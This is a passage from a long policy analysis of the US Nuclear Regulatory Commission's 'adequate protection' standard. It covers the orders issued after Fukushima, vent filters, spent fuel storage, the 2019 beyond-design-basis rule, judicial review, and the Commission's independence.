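There is a good argument for using the mean if the aim is to limit the number of accidents across the country, since a hundred plants like this one would together average slightly less than one damaged core per century. But the Atomic Energy Act requires a finding about each plant, and the safety of the other ninety-nine does not protect the people who live near this one. They could reasonably ask for a figure that the NRC is confident their own plant does not exceed. The Act does not state how confident the agency must be, so a number would not settle the matter unless the Commission also chose which estimate to compare with it.

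The plant could also cross the line without any physical change. Suppose that the model left out earthquakes, and that adding them raises the mean by 3 in 100,000, to 11 in 100,000. The owner must now reduce the risk whatever it costs. One accident in the model contributes 4 in 100,000 because the analysts assumed that operators would miss a step one time in five. A new study suggests one time in ten, which halves that contribution and lowers the mean to 9 in 100,000, back under the line.

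Both corrections may be right. But when millions of dollars depend on the estimate, the owner has a strong reason to pay for studies that are likely to lower it and little reason to look for hazards that would raise it. The NRC would need enough experts of its own to check the studies and look for what they left out.

### How far a number would help

The best argument for a number is that it would make the NRC's decisions easier to compare. If the NRC ordered an expensive repair at a plant with a risk of 9 in 100,000 and allowed another to run at 20 in 100,000, it would have to explain why. At present it can find both plants adequate, or only one, without referring to a common measure. A number would also make it harder for cost to influence a particular finding, because the Commission would have set the number before anyone knew which owner would have to pay.

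Cost could still influence where the commissioners set the limit. If they knew that ten plants would fail a limit of 1 in 10,000 and none would fail a limit of 3 in 10,000, they would have a strong reason to prefer the looser one. The 1987 ruling forbids them to choose it on grounds of cost. Because they would have to set the limit in a rule that the public could comment on and a court could review, that ban would be easier to enforce than it is across hundreds of separate findings.

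A limit on core damage would still be much harder to check than a dose limit or a speed limit. A worker's badge records the dose, and a police officer can measure a car's speed, but nobody can measure core damage frequency at a single plant. A plant with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit, would have a 96 per cent chance of running for 40 years without core damage. From that record alone, an inspector could not tell it from a plant that met the limit, so all the evidence that a plant complied would come from the model.

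The models also leave out some sources of risk. The advisory committee mentioned a plant's actual equipment layout and how its organisation works, neither of which the risk assessments of the time covered. At Davis-Besse, the staff's estimate covered the cracked nozzles but not the corrosion of the reactor's lid, so even a result below the limit would have been misleading.

These objections are strong against a single pass-fail line. They are much weaker against Travers's proposal, because a threshold that triggers a closer review does not have to be exactly right. In the worked example, the staff could presume the plant was adequate at 8 in 100,000 and still ask why the upper estimate was so high. They would look again when earthquakes pushed the mean over the threshold, and they would question the new study of operators before accepting it. Some thresholds could be descriptive, to cover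 dangers such as sabotage that nobody can quantify.

The Commission had said in 1988 that no definition could prevent every misuse, and the zone would not have prevented every misuse either. Officials would still have made the final judgment, and an owner or a campaigner might still have thought it wrong. But owners and campaigners could have seen which threshold the plant missed and the staff's reasons for accepting or rejecting it, and compared those reasons with the ones given for other plants.

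## The measures proposed after Fukushima and the legal ground given for each

After the Fukushima accident, the NRC had to choose new safety measures for US plants and a legal ground for each, without any written threshold for adequate protection. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off all alternating-current power at five of Fukushima Daiichi's six reactors, and within three days the operators could no longer cool three of them. The operators also struggled to open the vents that relieve pressure inside the containment, and they did not know how much water was left in the spent fuel pools.

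The NRC staff proposed a measure for each problem. Owners would have portable pumps and generators, and strategies for using them to cool the fuel without power or the normal source of cooling water. Boiling water reactors with the Mark I containment, or the related Mark II, would have reliable "hardened" vents. Every spent fuel pool would have instruments that showed a much wider range of water levels.

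### The vote of December 2011

The NRC's 2011 task force, whose call for a new framework the Commission later declined, wanted the agency to impose these improvements by redefining adequate protection. It pointed out that the NRC had ordered new security measures on adequate-protection grounds after the attacks of 11 September 2001, without finding an imminent threat to any plant. *NRC's Post-Fukushima Response* (Lyman, 2011) reports that on 15 December 2011 four of the five commissioners voted to decide separately whether each measure was needed for adequate protection. According to a summary of NRC votes from Senator Markey's office, the four thought it premature to decide that question. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, wanted to move faster.

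Edwin Lyman of UCS feared that any measure not labeled "adequate protection" would fail the cost test, because the NRC's methods for estimating benefits dated from before the accident. He gave the example of emergency plans for accidents at several reactors on one site. The NRC's risk models covered accidents at one reactor at a time, so they would show almost no benefit from planning for accidents at several at once. The agency could fix the models, but the Commission had postponed the new framework until it had dealt with the individual measures.

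This is a good objection to the cost test as the NRC then applied it, but a weaker one to the vote. The backfit rule requires a reason for each new requirement, and one accident can show that a plant needs better pumps without showing that it needs better gauges, a distinction the commissioners soon drew.

### Why two orders got the label and one did not

In February 2012 the staff sent the Commission three draft orders. R. W. Borchardt, the agency's executive director for operations and its most senior staff member, proposed the redefinition exception for all three in *Proposed Orders and Requests for Information in Response to Lessons Learned* (Borchardt, 2012). He wrote that existing requirements provided adequate protection, but that Fukushima had shown how an extreme natural event could defeat several layers of safety at once. The staff therefore wanted every plant to reach a higher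 level of protection by the end of 2016. If the commissioners did not accept that reasoning, they could exempt the orders from the backfit rule.

Commissioner William Ostendorff agreed that the backup equipment and the vents were matters of adequate protection, but he did not think the required level of protection had changed. In *Commissioner Ostendorff's Comments on SECY-12-0025*, he argued that the NRC normally raises that level by writing a general rule, and uses orders when an unexpected event shows that complying with existing requirements is not enough. He thought these orders were issued for the latter reason, since they built on equipment the agency had required after the 2001 attacks and on lessons about hardened vents from its 1989 letter to plant owners. He therefore wanted to use the necessity exception and leave any redefinition to a later rulemaking in which the public could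 comment.

His distinction between rules and orders does not fit these orders very well. The backup equipment order covered every power reactor in the country, so in practice it set a new minimum, and the 1988 preamble did not limit redefinition of adequate protection to rulemaking. His claim that the orders mostly codified "current regulatory expectations" is also hard to reconcile with the necessity exception, which requires significant new information or a gap in the regulations. If the NRC already expected owners to take these measures, it had learned less from the accident than its use of the exception implied.

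The strategies that owners had developed after 2001, however, assumed damage to part of one reactor. The Commission explained in its *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012) that Fukushima had shown that an external event could affect several reactors on a site, and several safety functions at each. Requirements written for a local explosion or fire did not cover such an event. This is a reasonable case for the necessity exception, even if no one could say how likely such an event was at a US plant.

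Jaczko supported all three orders as adequate protection for a different reason. In *Chairman Jaczko's Comments on SECY-12-0025*, he accepted that the events in question were very unlikely, but wrote that Fukushima had reinforced the view that any nuclear accident harming the public or the environment is "inherently unacceptable to society". This judgment about how much risk people should have to bear suits the redefinition exception better than the necessity exception. Two commissioners could thus vote for the same equipment, one because they thought the agency had learned something about the risk, and the other stressing that society would not accept it.

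The Commission adopted Ostendorff's position. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC issues first lessons-learned orders* reported that the commissioners had replaced the staff's wording about redefining the level of protection with a statement that the measures were "necessary to ensure adequate protection". Ostendorff's marked-up drafts show that this took only a small edit. The technical reasons in the final order on backup equipment closely follow those in Borchardt's paper, which had supported a redefinition.

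For the pool instruments, the staff argued that responders in Japan had feared that a pool was boiling dry and had misdirected their efforts because they could not check. Ostendorff, who knew from years of work with naval reactors how distracting a bad instrument could be, agreed that reliable gauges mattered. But he did not think Fukushima showed that missing gauges had led to any release of radiation, and the backup equipment would already reduce the risk to the pools. He concluded that the measure was not necessary for adequate protection.

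The staff had not done a cost analysis either, so the only ground left was an administrative exemption, in which the Commission excuses itself from its own backfit rule. It had officially done so only once before, in 2009, for a rule on aircraft impacts at new reactors. NRC's *Final Regulations and Orders Directed to Nuclear Power Reactors*, a table of the legal grounds for each action, describes the exemption as "highly exceptional" and limited to the lessons of Fukushima.

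Owners have reason to dislike this precedent. The Commission required them to buy equipment without finding that it was needed for adequate protection or that its benefits justified the cost, the two findings on which the backfit rule is based. But the exemption also kept the Commission from stretching the meaning of "adequate protection." Without the exemption, commissioners who wanted the gauges quickly would have had a strong incentive to call them necessary for adequate protection, and later officials could have cited that decision.

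### Safe to run, but in need of more protection

In its order on backup equipment, the NRC wrote that US plants could keep running because they did not pose "an imminent threat to public health and safety", but also that additional requirements were needed to provide adequate protection. These claims seem to contradict each other, because it is hard to see how a plant that needed the equipment to be adequately safe was adequately safe without it.

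Part of the answer is that a risk can be too high to accept permanently but low enough to accept for a few years. Suppose, with invented figures, that the required level allows a severe accident once in 10,000 years, and new information puts one plant's risk at once in 5,000 years. If the owner takes five years to install the equipment, the chance of an accident during those years is about 1 in 1,000, compared with 1 in 2,000 if the plant had met the required level. A regulator could reasonably accept the difference to avoid a shutdown or a rushed installation, and still refuse to let the plant run for another 30 years at that risk.

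This agrees with the Commission's 1988 statement that adequate protection has short-term and long-term aspects. It also agrees with the agency's later directive, which requires staff who invoke an adequate-protection exception to say whether there is an imminent threat. This requirement would be unnecessary if every such finding implied an imminent threat.

But the explanation only partly resolves the problem. The Atomic Energy Act makes adequate protection a condition for operating a plant, and the 1987 ruling barred the Commission from weighing the cost of a shutdown against it. On a strict reading, a plant that lacks something necessary for adequate protection may not run until it has it. The Commission wrote that the new measures would let it "continue to have reasonable assurance", which suggests that the plants were already adequately protected. That is hard to reconcile with the idea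 that they needed the measures for adequate protection.

The staff's version avoided most of this difficulty. Under a redefinition, the plants met the old level in 2012 and had until the end of 2016 to meet the new one. Nobody would have had to explain how a plant could fall short of a fixed level and stay open, only why the new level should take effect gradually. The necessity exception had the advantage of not committing the commissioners to a new level of protection that campaigners could then apply to other hazards. Ostendorff gave a different reason, that the public and the advisory committee should have a say first.

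### Filters on the vents

Venting lets gas out of a containment before the pressure damages it. The gas carries little radioactive material if the fuel is intact but can carry a great deal if the fuel has melted, and a filter would trap much of that material. The staff had left filters out of the first vent order because of unresolved technical and policy questions, though the industry had warned that adding filters later might mean modifying the vents. Jaczko wanted a decision by the summer of 2012 so that owners would not have to design their vents twice.

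The staff recommended filters that November. They did not argue that filters were necessary for adequate protection, so the proposal had to meet the cost test. They estimated the cost at roughly $15 million per reactor and acknowledged that it exceeded the benefits they could express in dollars. They relied instead on factors they had not quantified, mainly the importance of the containment as the last barrier after a core has melted and the uncertainty about how such an accident would develop.

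The argument is reasonable in principle, because the cost test in section 50.109 does not require every benefit to have a dollar value. Preventing an accident that engineers expect once in 50,000 years has a small expected benefit even if the accident would ruin a region, and that benefit depends on estimates nobody can check. But an owner could make the same complaint about unquantified benefits as about the adequate-protection label. If the dollar benefits of a filter came to $2 million (an invented figure), officials would have to decide that the remaining benefits were worth at least $13 million, and the rule has no method for doing so. If they can decide this freely, the cost test restrains them very little.

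NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2012 Commission Papers* dates the vote to 19 March 2013, nearly three weeks after owners' plans for the original vents were due. The commissioners required stronger vents but did not order filters. They sent the question of filtering to a rulemaking, which they ended in 2015. *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group Beyond Nuclear, reported that only Allison Macfarlane, Jaczko's successor as chairman, supported the staff's proposal for an order. The group called the result a denial of public safety to save the industry money.

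Cost affected the result, but that was lawful if the plants were adequately safe without filters. The critics therefore had to show that the plants were not adequately safe without them, as the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS) had tried to do for the Mark I containment in 1987. Their best evidence was the Commission's own treatment of the vents. Commissioner Kristine Svinicki had argued that a vent would need a filter only after so many failures that the situation would not arise at a US reactor. UCS's *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* replied that the same failures must happen before anyone uses the vent at all, and that all five commissioners had voted for hardened vents.

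UCS was only partly right. Operators may open a vent early to help cool the core and prevent damage, which was the purpose of the 2012 order. A filter matters mainly if the fuel has been damaged, which requires at least one more failure. So the Commission was consistent in calling the vent necessary and the filter optional.

The reply became stronger in June 2013, when the Commission issued a new vent order that also covered operation after core damage, which is when a filter is useful. The NRC gave separate legal grounds for the order's two parts. It reaffirmed that vents for preventing or limiting core damage were needed for adequate protection. For the requirement that the same vents keep working during a severe accident, it prepared a cost analysis.

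The Commission therefore applied the adequate-protection label to one pipe's use before the core melts, and the cost test to its use afterwards. This distinction has a sensible basis, since preventing an accident protects people more reliably than limiting its effects. But the backup equipment order had also covered the containment, which matters most after the fuel is damaged, so the Commission had not consistently followed the boundary between prevention and mitigation.

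### Moving spent fuel out of the pools

Spent reactor fuel stays hot for years and sits under water in a pool. Most US plant owners pack these pools tightly because they have nowhere else to send the fuel. If a pool drained, the fuel could overheat and catch fire. Moving the older fuel into dry casks, which need no pumps or water, would leave less radioactive material in the pool to burn and more room for the rest to cool.

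In 2013 the staff studied whether to require owners to move spent fuel from pools to casks over five years. They found that the predicted risks were below the safety goals' health objectives, and that the cost of 10 to 15 extra casks per reactor exceeded the benefits multiplied by the chance of an accident. One commissioner objected in the NRC's vote sheets that the staff had analysed only one limited option and had not studied how fuel is managed in the pools well enough to support any conclusion. The majority accepted the staff's advice in 2014 and required nothing further.

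In a 2017 critique in *Science*, Lyman and two Princeton University researchers, Michael Schoeppner and Frank von Hippel, argued that the NRC had screened out the measure with a method that did not properly account for the contamination of large areas of land. The agency had counted no damage beyond 50 miles, assumed that contaminated areas could be cleaned up within a year, and left out terrorism. It estimated the average damage from a pool fire at about $125 billion. The critics estimated about $2 trillion, with some eight million people forced to move. The casks would cost about $50 million per pool and cut the release from a fire by about 99 per cent.

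A rough calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the casks prevent all the damage from a fire, that the benefit lasts 20 years and that future benefits are not discounted. With damage of $125 billion, the casks pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a fire is at least

$50 million ÷ ($125 billion × 20) = 1 in 50,000

If a fire would cause $2 trillion in damage, as the critics estimate, the casks are worthwhile at a chance of fire as low as 1 in 800,000, one-sixteenth of the previous threshold.

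Greater damage alone does not settle the argument in the critics' favour. In its study of a severe earthquake at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the NRC staff put the yearly chance of a release from the pool at about 1 in 10 million or less. At that rate, preventing even a $2 trillion accident has an expected benefit of only $4 million over 20 years, less than a tenth of the cost. The critics would also have to show that a fire is more likely than the staff estimated. The staff's figure covered one earthquake at one plant, and including other sites and other causes, such as sabotage, would raise it. Nobody has a good estimate of how much terrorism would add. Without one, the agency would struggle to justify an order if it must show a benefit in dollars, but it also cannot be confident that there is no benefit.

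The critique is more damaging to the NRC's use of the health objectives, which measure the risk that people near a plant will die. Authorities can keep that risk low after a pool fire by moving everyone away, so an accident that emptied several cities might barely change the figures the staff compared with the goals. According to the index, the Commission voted on a paper about economic consequences, which include contaminated land, the day after the filter vote. It kept its existing approach, which counts such losses mainly in cost-benefit analysis. This is a defensible reading of the Act, which refers to "health and safety". But it means that a requirement meant to prevent mass displacement rather than deaths can hardly ever qualify as adequate protection, however many people would be displaced, and must pass the cost test through estimates like those above.

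The issue has not entirely disappeared. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025) concerns a staff paper on denying a petition and ending a rulemaking about keeping spent fuel pools cool for long periods without operators present.

### The 2019 rule

Orders bind only the licensees that receive them, so the NRC also set out to write the 2012 requirements into its regulations. It proposed a rule in November 2015. The final rule, *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019), turned the orders on backup equipment and pool instruments into general requirements. Most of the dispute was about what else the rule should contain.

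One proposal would have required owners to be able to estimate radiation doses from several releases at once, for example from two reactors and a pool on the same site. The NRC had called this necessary for adequate protection. A commenter objected that the agency had not shown the requirement was necessary, and quoted the limit that the 1988 preamble put on the necessity exception. In NRC's *Backfitting and Issue Finality Assessment Supporting the Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2016), the staff agreed that their justification was insufficient and removed the requirement. Owners were already developing the capability voluntarily.

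This shows that the limit can restrain the agency when somebody invokes it. The requirement was also close to the one Lyman had given in 2011 as an example of what the cost test would block. The staff could have answered the commenter by pointing to a gap in the regulations. Three reactors had released radioactive material at Fukushima, but the existing rules did not require a combined estimate. Voluntary work made the requirement seem less urgent, but the 2011 task force had criticised the agency for relying on voluntary measures it could not enforce.

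The larger dispute was about floods and earthquakes. In March 2012, alongside the orders, the NRC had asked owners to recalculate these hazards with current methods, and some of the results were higher than the plants had been designed for. The proposed rule would have required owners to deal with the new estimates, either through their backup strategies or through measures for a particular event. For example, if a plant was designed for a 6-metre flood and the new estimate is 7.5 metres, pumps stored at 6.5 metres would be under water in the new flood.

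The Commission removed this requirement in January 2019 by three votes to two. Under the final rule, owners must reasonably protect the equipment against natural events as large as those assumed in the plant's original design. Owners may still store it higher, and many had allowed extra margin, but the rule does not require either.

A marked-up copy of the NRC assessment contains both the staff's 2016 reasoning and the reasoning that replaced it. In 2016 the staff treated the updated hazards as an essential part of the backup equipment order, so they concluded that the requirement was not a new backfit and needed no further justification. They relied on a March 2015 Commission memorandum that approved their view that owners needed to address the new flood estimates.

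The revised text draws the opposite conclusion from the same memorandum. The staff had asked the commissioners to affirm that the requirement was needed for adequate protection, and the commissioners had not said so. The revised text argues that if they had meant to affirm it, they would also have had to discuss whether there was an imminent threat, and they had not. It concludes that the requirement was a new backfit that had to pass the cost test. Both readings can be accurate about what the Commission approved, because it could want owners to consider the new floods without declaring that the law required it. But the commissioners' silence about an imminent threat is weak evidence of what they thought was adequate.

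The majority had a better reason, based on how the new estimates were made. The NRC's current methods for choosing the floods and earthquakes that a new reactor must withstand are deliberately cautious, so an old plant that falls short of the result is not necessarily unsafe. The majority thought that a general requirement would not substantially increase safety, and that the agency should order improvements plant by plant where its review of the new estimates showed a need. An earlier draft of the rule's notice, in the NRC records, had included the cost of dealing with the new hazards and found the rule as a whole justified, but the backfit rule requires a stricter finding.

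Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran objected that plants would have to prepare only for hazards calculated decades earlier, when the science was much less advanced, and not for those that current science showed could occur at their sites. Under the majority's approach, the NRC would also have to make a separate case for every plant. Jaczko had anticipated this problem in his 2012 vote, warning that requests for information do not oblige an owner to fix anything. He thought a fundamental lesson of Fukushima was that nobody had acted on evidence of hazards beyond the plant's design.

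The dissenters had the better argument on the narrower question of consistency. Backup pumps are useless if the flood that makes them necessary also disables them, and the 2012 order had required "reasonable protection" for them. It is difficult to call the pumps necessary for adequate protection while treating their survival in the latest estimated flood as an optional improvement. The majority could answer that the pumps were meant for many kinds of emergency and that the new flood estimates were too cautious to serve as a minimum. That answer is more convincing where the old and new estimates differ little than where a plant could not have used the equipment at all in the newly estimated flood.

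The same revision removed requirements for staffing, communications and drills. It kept the duty to train people for the strategies but dropped proposed requirements on their qualifications and on how owners must design the training. In 2016 the staff had argued that an owner without enough people or working communications could not carry out the strategies, so these were necessary for adequate protection too. According to the later text, the 2012 order was already sufficient, nobody had produced new information, and inspectors had found owners doing these things under existing guidance. One change was still classed as necessary for adequate protection. It corrected a reference in the rules for plants with newer licences so that owners who close a reactor must keep certain emergency procedures until they have removed the fuel, which might make a difference of only days.

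### New facts or a new judgment

Fukushima provided new facts of the kind the necessity exception requires, but those facts did not determine which exception the NRC used. The staff and Ostendorff relied on largely the same lessons. The commissioners could change the legal ground in 2012 by editing a few sentences because there was no written level of adequate protection to show whether they were restoring that level or raising it.

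The Commission found the equipment necessary in 2012 but found protection against the newly estimated floods unnecessary in 2019. Yet the flood estimates were more specific than anything in the 2012 order, which had not relied on a new estimate of the danger at any particular US plant. If new facts had been decisive, the case for flood protection would have looked at least as strong as the case for the equipment. The majority discounted the flood estimates because they came partly from more cautious methods, but whether a cautious estimate is the right one for judging an old plant is itself a question about how much risk to accept.

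The staff's original proposal therefore described the 2012 decisions more accurately than the final orders did. The accident gave the commissioners a reason to reconsider risks they had previously accepted, and four years of recalculated flood estimates gave their successors another. Both times, the commissioners had to decide what risks people near the plants should be asked to tolerate, and the necessity exception let them do so without stating what they had decided.

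## How often the label is used and who can challenge it

The owners' and critics' complaints are both partly about how often the NRC uses the adequate-protection label, and the agency's own lists allow a rough count. The label should appear often in the NRC's records if officials stretched it to avoid the cost test, and hardly at all if they withheld it to spare owners.

The NRC made a table of the final rules and orders for power reactors that it issued without a backfit analysis, the study that the cost test requires. The table has 38 entries, each with the agency's reason for omitting the analysis.

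| Reason the NRC gave, January 2010 to September 2014 | Rules | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | 0 | 0 |
| Necessity exception, for the whole action | 0 | 2 |
| Adequate protection, for part of the action | 1 | 1 |
| Redefinition exception | 0 | 0 |
| Administrative exemption from the backfit rule | 0 | 1 |
| Not a backfit, or outside the backfit rule | 33 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 4 |

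Four entries rely wholly or partly on adequate protection. Three are orders issued after the Fukushima accident, one on backup equipment and two on vents. The fourth is one change in a 2011 rule that adopted newer editions of the engineering codes for pressure equipment.

Most of the 33 rules in the "not a backfit" row had little to do with how safe a reactor must be. Eight set fees or insurance amounts that Congress required, six made corrections or changed agency procedure, four dealt with environmental reviews, and five gave owners a voluntary option. The other ten mostly concerned radioactive material that companies ship, store or use outside the reactor.

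The Commission's 1988 forecast that redefinitions would be rare was right for these years. But in 2012 the commissioners replaced the staff's proposed redefinition with a finding of necessity, so the zero in that row is partly a result of how they worded three orders.

### The label and the cost test side by side

The table leaves out measures that went through the cost test, so it can't show how often officials used the label instead. NRC's *List of Regulatory Actions That Rely Upon the Qualitative Consideration of Factors* partly fills that gap. It covers 29 rules and orders from 2004 to 2013, mostly ones in which the staff weighed benefits they could not put into numbers. The NRC classed 18 of them as not backfits. For the other 11, it relied at least partly on adequate protection in five cases and on the cost test in four, and it exempted two.

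The five cases are two of the Fukushima orders and three security measures: the 2007 rule on the attackers a plant must repel, a 2008 rule on protecting sensitive security information, and a 2011 proposal on guards' weapons and background checks. So when the NRC added to owners' duties, it used the label about as often as the cost test. This gives some support to the owners, though 11 cases is a small number and the NRC did not select them to answer this question.

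Among the measures on the same list that have cost estimates, the most expensive went through the cost test. The NRC put the net cost of its 2009 plant security rule at between $590 million and $857 million, depending on the discount rate, and that of its 2008 rule on workers' fitness for duty at between $445 million and $694 million. It did not put a dollar value on either rule's benefits. The weapons proposal, by contrast, would have cost $47 million to $70 million, and the rule on security information $16 million to $19 million. The comparison is incomplete because the list has no cost estimates for the Fukushima orders that carried the label. Still, officials who can justify a rule costing as much as $857 million by benefits they haven't quantified don't need the label to avoid the test. Owners may have more reason to complain about how loosely the NRC applies the test than about how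 often the agency skips it.

Both lists consist of measures that apply to many plants or companies. For backfits at single plants, the best figure is still from the 1988 Federal Register notice, which reported that most of those in the first year of the 1985 rule were for compliance. At least one, at the Palisades reactor in Michigan, was for adequate protection. The reactor shut itself down in May 1986 after its turbine controls lost power and the turbine's valves closed. In *Evaluation of NRC Staff Imposed Backfit*, Keppler (1986), who ran the NRC's regional office, justified a backfit there as necessary to ensure "no undue risk", the older name for adequate protection. NUBARG searched for such cases the following year and found none.

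### What a count cannot show

Counting what the NRC issued is a weak test of the owners' complaint and almost no test of the critics' complaint. Suppose the staff examine 20 hazards, use the label for two and drop the other 18. The record shows two uses whether all 18 were harmless or the staff dropped half of them to spare owners. The staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse but never issued it, so it would not appear in the count.

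Early classification can also keep a hazard out of the record. *Unresolved Safety Issues in Nuclear Power Plant Licensing* (1980), a note in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law, describes how the NRC responded when Congress told it in 1977 to identify its unresolved safety issues. The staff began with more than 100 issues that affected several plants and classified 17 of them as unresolved safety issues. Robert Pollard, a nuclear engineer and critic of the agency, told a Senate subcommittee that the staff had done this through "a series of disingenuous techniques". In each plant's safety evaluation, the staff had to explain why the plant could run despite a significant unresolved issue, but not despite one they had ranked lower. Ranking the issues was sensible and the short list may well have been right, but an outsider could check it only by redoing the ranking.

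Owners' protections also have gaps. In the mid-1980s GAO found that NRC staff were imposing some backfits outside the agency's tracking systems, because managers and technical staff disagreed about what a backfit was. When staff classify a measure as "not a backfit", they avoid both the cost test and the need to call the measure adequate protection. In 2006 the staff proposed a letter to owners about electrical faults that a fire might cause. They estimated that its costs would exceed its benefits by $53 million to $67 million, and classified it as not a backfit. The Commission refused to issue it. Owners looking for evasion have good reason to check such classifications, since an adequate-protection finding at least requires a written evaluation.

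### What an owner can do

An owner that objects to a backfit can first appeal inside the agency, as Exelon did successfully over Byron and Braidwood. The Nuclear Energy Institute later urged the NRC to expect staff who invoke an exception to match the rigour of the review panel's analysis in that case.

If the NRC issues a formal order, the owner can demand a hearing before a licensing board, where the staff must defend the order. If the staff make the order effective immediately, the owner can ask the board to suspend it by arguing that the staff lack adequate evidence. The owner can then ask the Commission to review the board's decision, and after that appeal to a federal court, which can set the order aside if the agency broke its own backfit rule or failed to give good reasons.

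Plant owners still have reasons not to challenge the label. Complying with an order may cost less than suing, and the company will need the same staff to approve its next licence amendment. The absence of court rulings against the label therefore doesn't prove that owners have no complaints. But owners can contest each use of it, so if officials often misused it, one would expect more appeals like Exelon's, including some about adequate protection.

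### What a member of the public can do

Anyone can ask the NRC to modify, suspend or revoke a licence under section 2.206 of its regulations. The director of the responsible office decides. The petitioner cannot appeal to the Commission, although the commissioners may choose to review the decision.

On the same day in March 1985, the Supreme Court decided two cases that together determine how courts treat the NRC's refusals to act on citizens' requests. In *Florida Power & Light Co. v. Lorion*, which concerned a request that the NRC suspend the licence of the Turkey Point plant in Florida, the Court held that challenges to such refusals go straight to the appeals courts. *Heckler v. Chaney* gave those courts a reason to dismiss them. Prisoners sentenced to death had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of unapproved drugs in executions, and it had refused. The Court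 held that judges should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce, because such a decision depends on how an agency allocates its limited resources and does not use the government's power against anybody.

Appeals courts soon applied this rule to nuclear plants. In 1988 the First Circuit declined to review the NRC's refusal of a petition about Pilgrim, a Massachusetts plant with a Mark I containment. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit did the same in a case about the Fermi 2 plant in Michigan, as did the Seventh Circuit in a case brought by Illinois petitioners. After the attacks of September 2001, the environmental group Riverkeeper asked the NRC to suspend operations at Indian Point, north of New York City, and to order stronger defences. The agency refused most of the request, and in *Riverkeeper v. Collins* (2004) the Second Circuit held that it could not review the refusal.

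*Heckler* allows exceptions. A court may review a refusal to act if Congress has given courts a standard for judging when the agency must act, or if the agency has adopted a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties. Petitioners have a reasonable argument under the first exception, because the Atomic Energy Act requires adequate protection and the backfit rule requires the Commission to order whatever it finds necessary for that protection. But the duty in the backfit rule arises only once the Commission "determines" that a measure is necessary, and it has made no such finding when it refuses a petition. The judges also saw nothing in the Act that specifies which hazards the NRC must pursue first.

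Other ways to challenge the NRC are narrow as well. In *Bellotti v. NRC* (1983), the D.C. Circuit let the agency deny Massachusetts's attorney general a hearing on an order to the Pilgrim plant. He wanted the order to go further, and the court held that the NRC could limit the hearing to whether the order should stand. In a licensing hearing, according to the 1980 note, an objector ordinarily has to accept the regulations as they are and can question them only by showing something special about the plant. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Texas and a local company could not challenge a licence for a spent fuel store in court, because neither had been a party to the NRC's proceeding.

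Campaigners do best when they challenge general rules. They can sue over a final rule, as UCS did in 1987 and 1989 and as Public Citizen did over the limit on the attackers a plant must defend against. They can also petition for a new rule, and under *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) courts can review a refusal, though with great deference to the agency. But a new rule takes years, and it is a poor remedy for a defect at a single plant, such as a cracked nozzle.

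Few rulings have found that officials misused the label or wrongly withheld it. This counts somewhat against owners, who had ways to obtain rulings on misuse, but hardly at all against critics, because the courts have mostly refused to consider whether the label was wrongly withheld. This difference in access to the courts also affects officials. One who orders an unnecessary repair can expect an appeal within months, while one who lets a hazard pass will usually face questions only if something goes wrong. Fear of an accident on their watch pushes officials the other way, and may be stronger than fear of a lawsuit. But where the evidence is doubtful, the legal procedures make it safer for officials to do nothing.

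### How far courts defer

When a court reaches the merits, it usually defers to the NRC. The practice began with *Power Reactor Development Co.* (1961), in which unions objected to an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission had let the company start building before making a final decision on whether the reactor would be safe to run. The Supreme Court allowed this and said that Congress had meant to give the agency wide latitude with a new technology.

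Lower courts also deferred to the agency. In 1968 the D.C. Circuit called the Atomic Energy Act "virtually unique" in how much responsibility it leaves to the agency. In a 1979 case about a plant planned for Porter County, Indiana, opponents argued that a regulator would never refuse to license a finished reactor after a company had spent so much on it. The court conceded that this might sometimes be true, but refused to turn it into "a presumption of infidelity to duty". The 1980 note concluded that the presumptions in the NRC's favour had together become impossible to rebut. In 1983, in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC*, the Supreme Court said that judges reviewing predictions at the frontiers of science must generally be "at their most deferential".

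*Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) then gave all federal agencies a similar advantage on questions of law. Courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

*Loper Bright* probably changes little about how safe a plant must be. The Court acknowledged that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, and mentioned "appropriate" and "reasonable" as words that do so. "Adequate" looks like the same kind of word, and the 1961 decision did not depend on *Chevron*. An opponent of the NRC could reply that *Loper Bright* also cites a nuclear statute that expressly tells the Commission to define "substantial safety hazard", and that Congress gave no such instruction for adequate protection. That argument might persuade a judge to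 look harder at an unusual reading, but it would not give the judge a level of safety to use in place of the NRC's.

*Loper Bright* matters more for yes-or-no questions, such as whether cost may affect the minimum. The D.C. Circuit answered that question in 1987, largely from its own reading of the Act, and a court would owe the NRC no deference if the agency now argued for the opposite answer. The 1987 ruling binds later panels of the D.C. Circuit, but other appeals courts and the Supreme Court could disagree with it, and they could draw on Judge Williams's objection about a desperate energy shortage. Another yes-or-no question is whether "health and safety" covers the loss of people's homes after an accident that kills nobody.

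### The President and the Commission

Congress designed the NRC to be independent of the White House. Commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, no more than three may belong to the same party, and the 1974 law that created the agency lets the President remove one only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman, who said the President gave no cause.

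A year later the Supreme Court largely removed the legal basis for objecting. *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, concerned two members of the Federal Trade Commission whom Trump had dismissed because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) reports that the Court ruled for him by six votes to three. The 1935 precedent that independent agencies had relied on now protects only a body that "exercises no part of the executive power". The NRC issues licences, inspects plants and fines owners, so it seems very unlikely to qualify. *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the President could use the ruling against the NRC.

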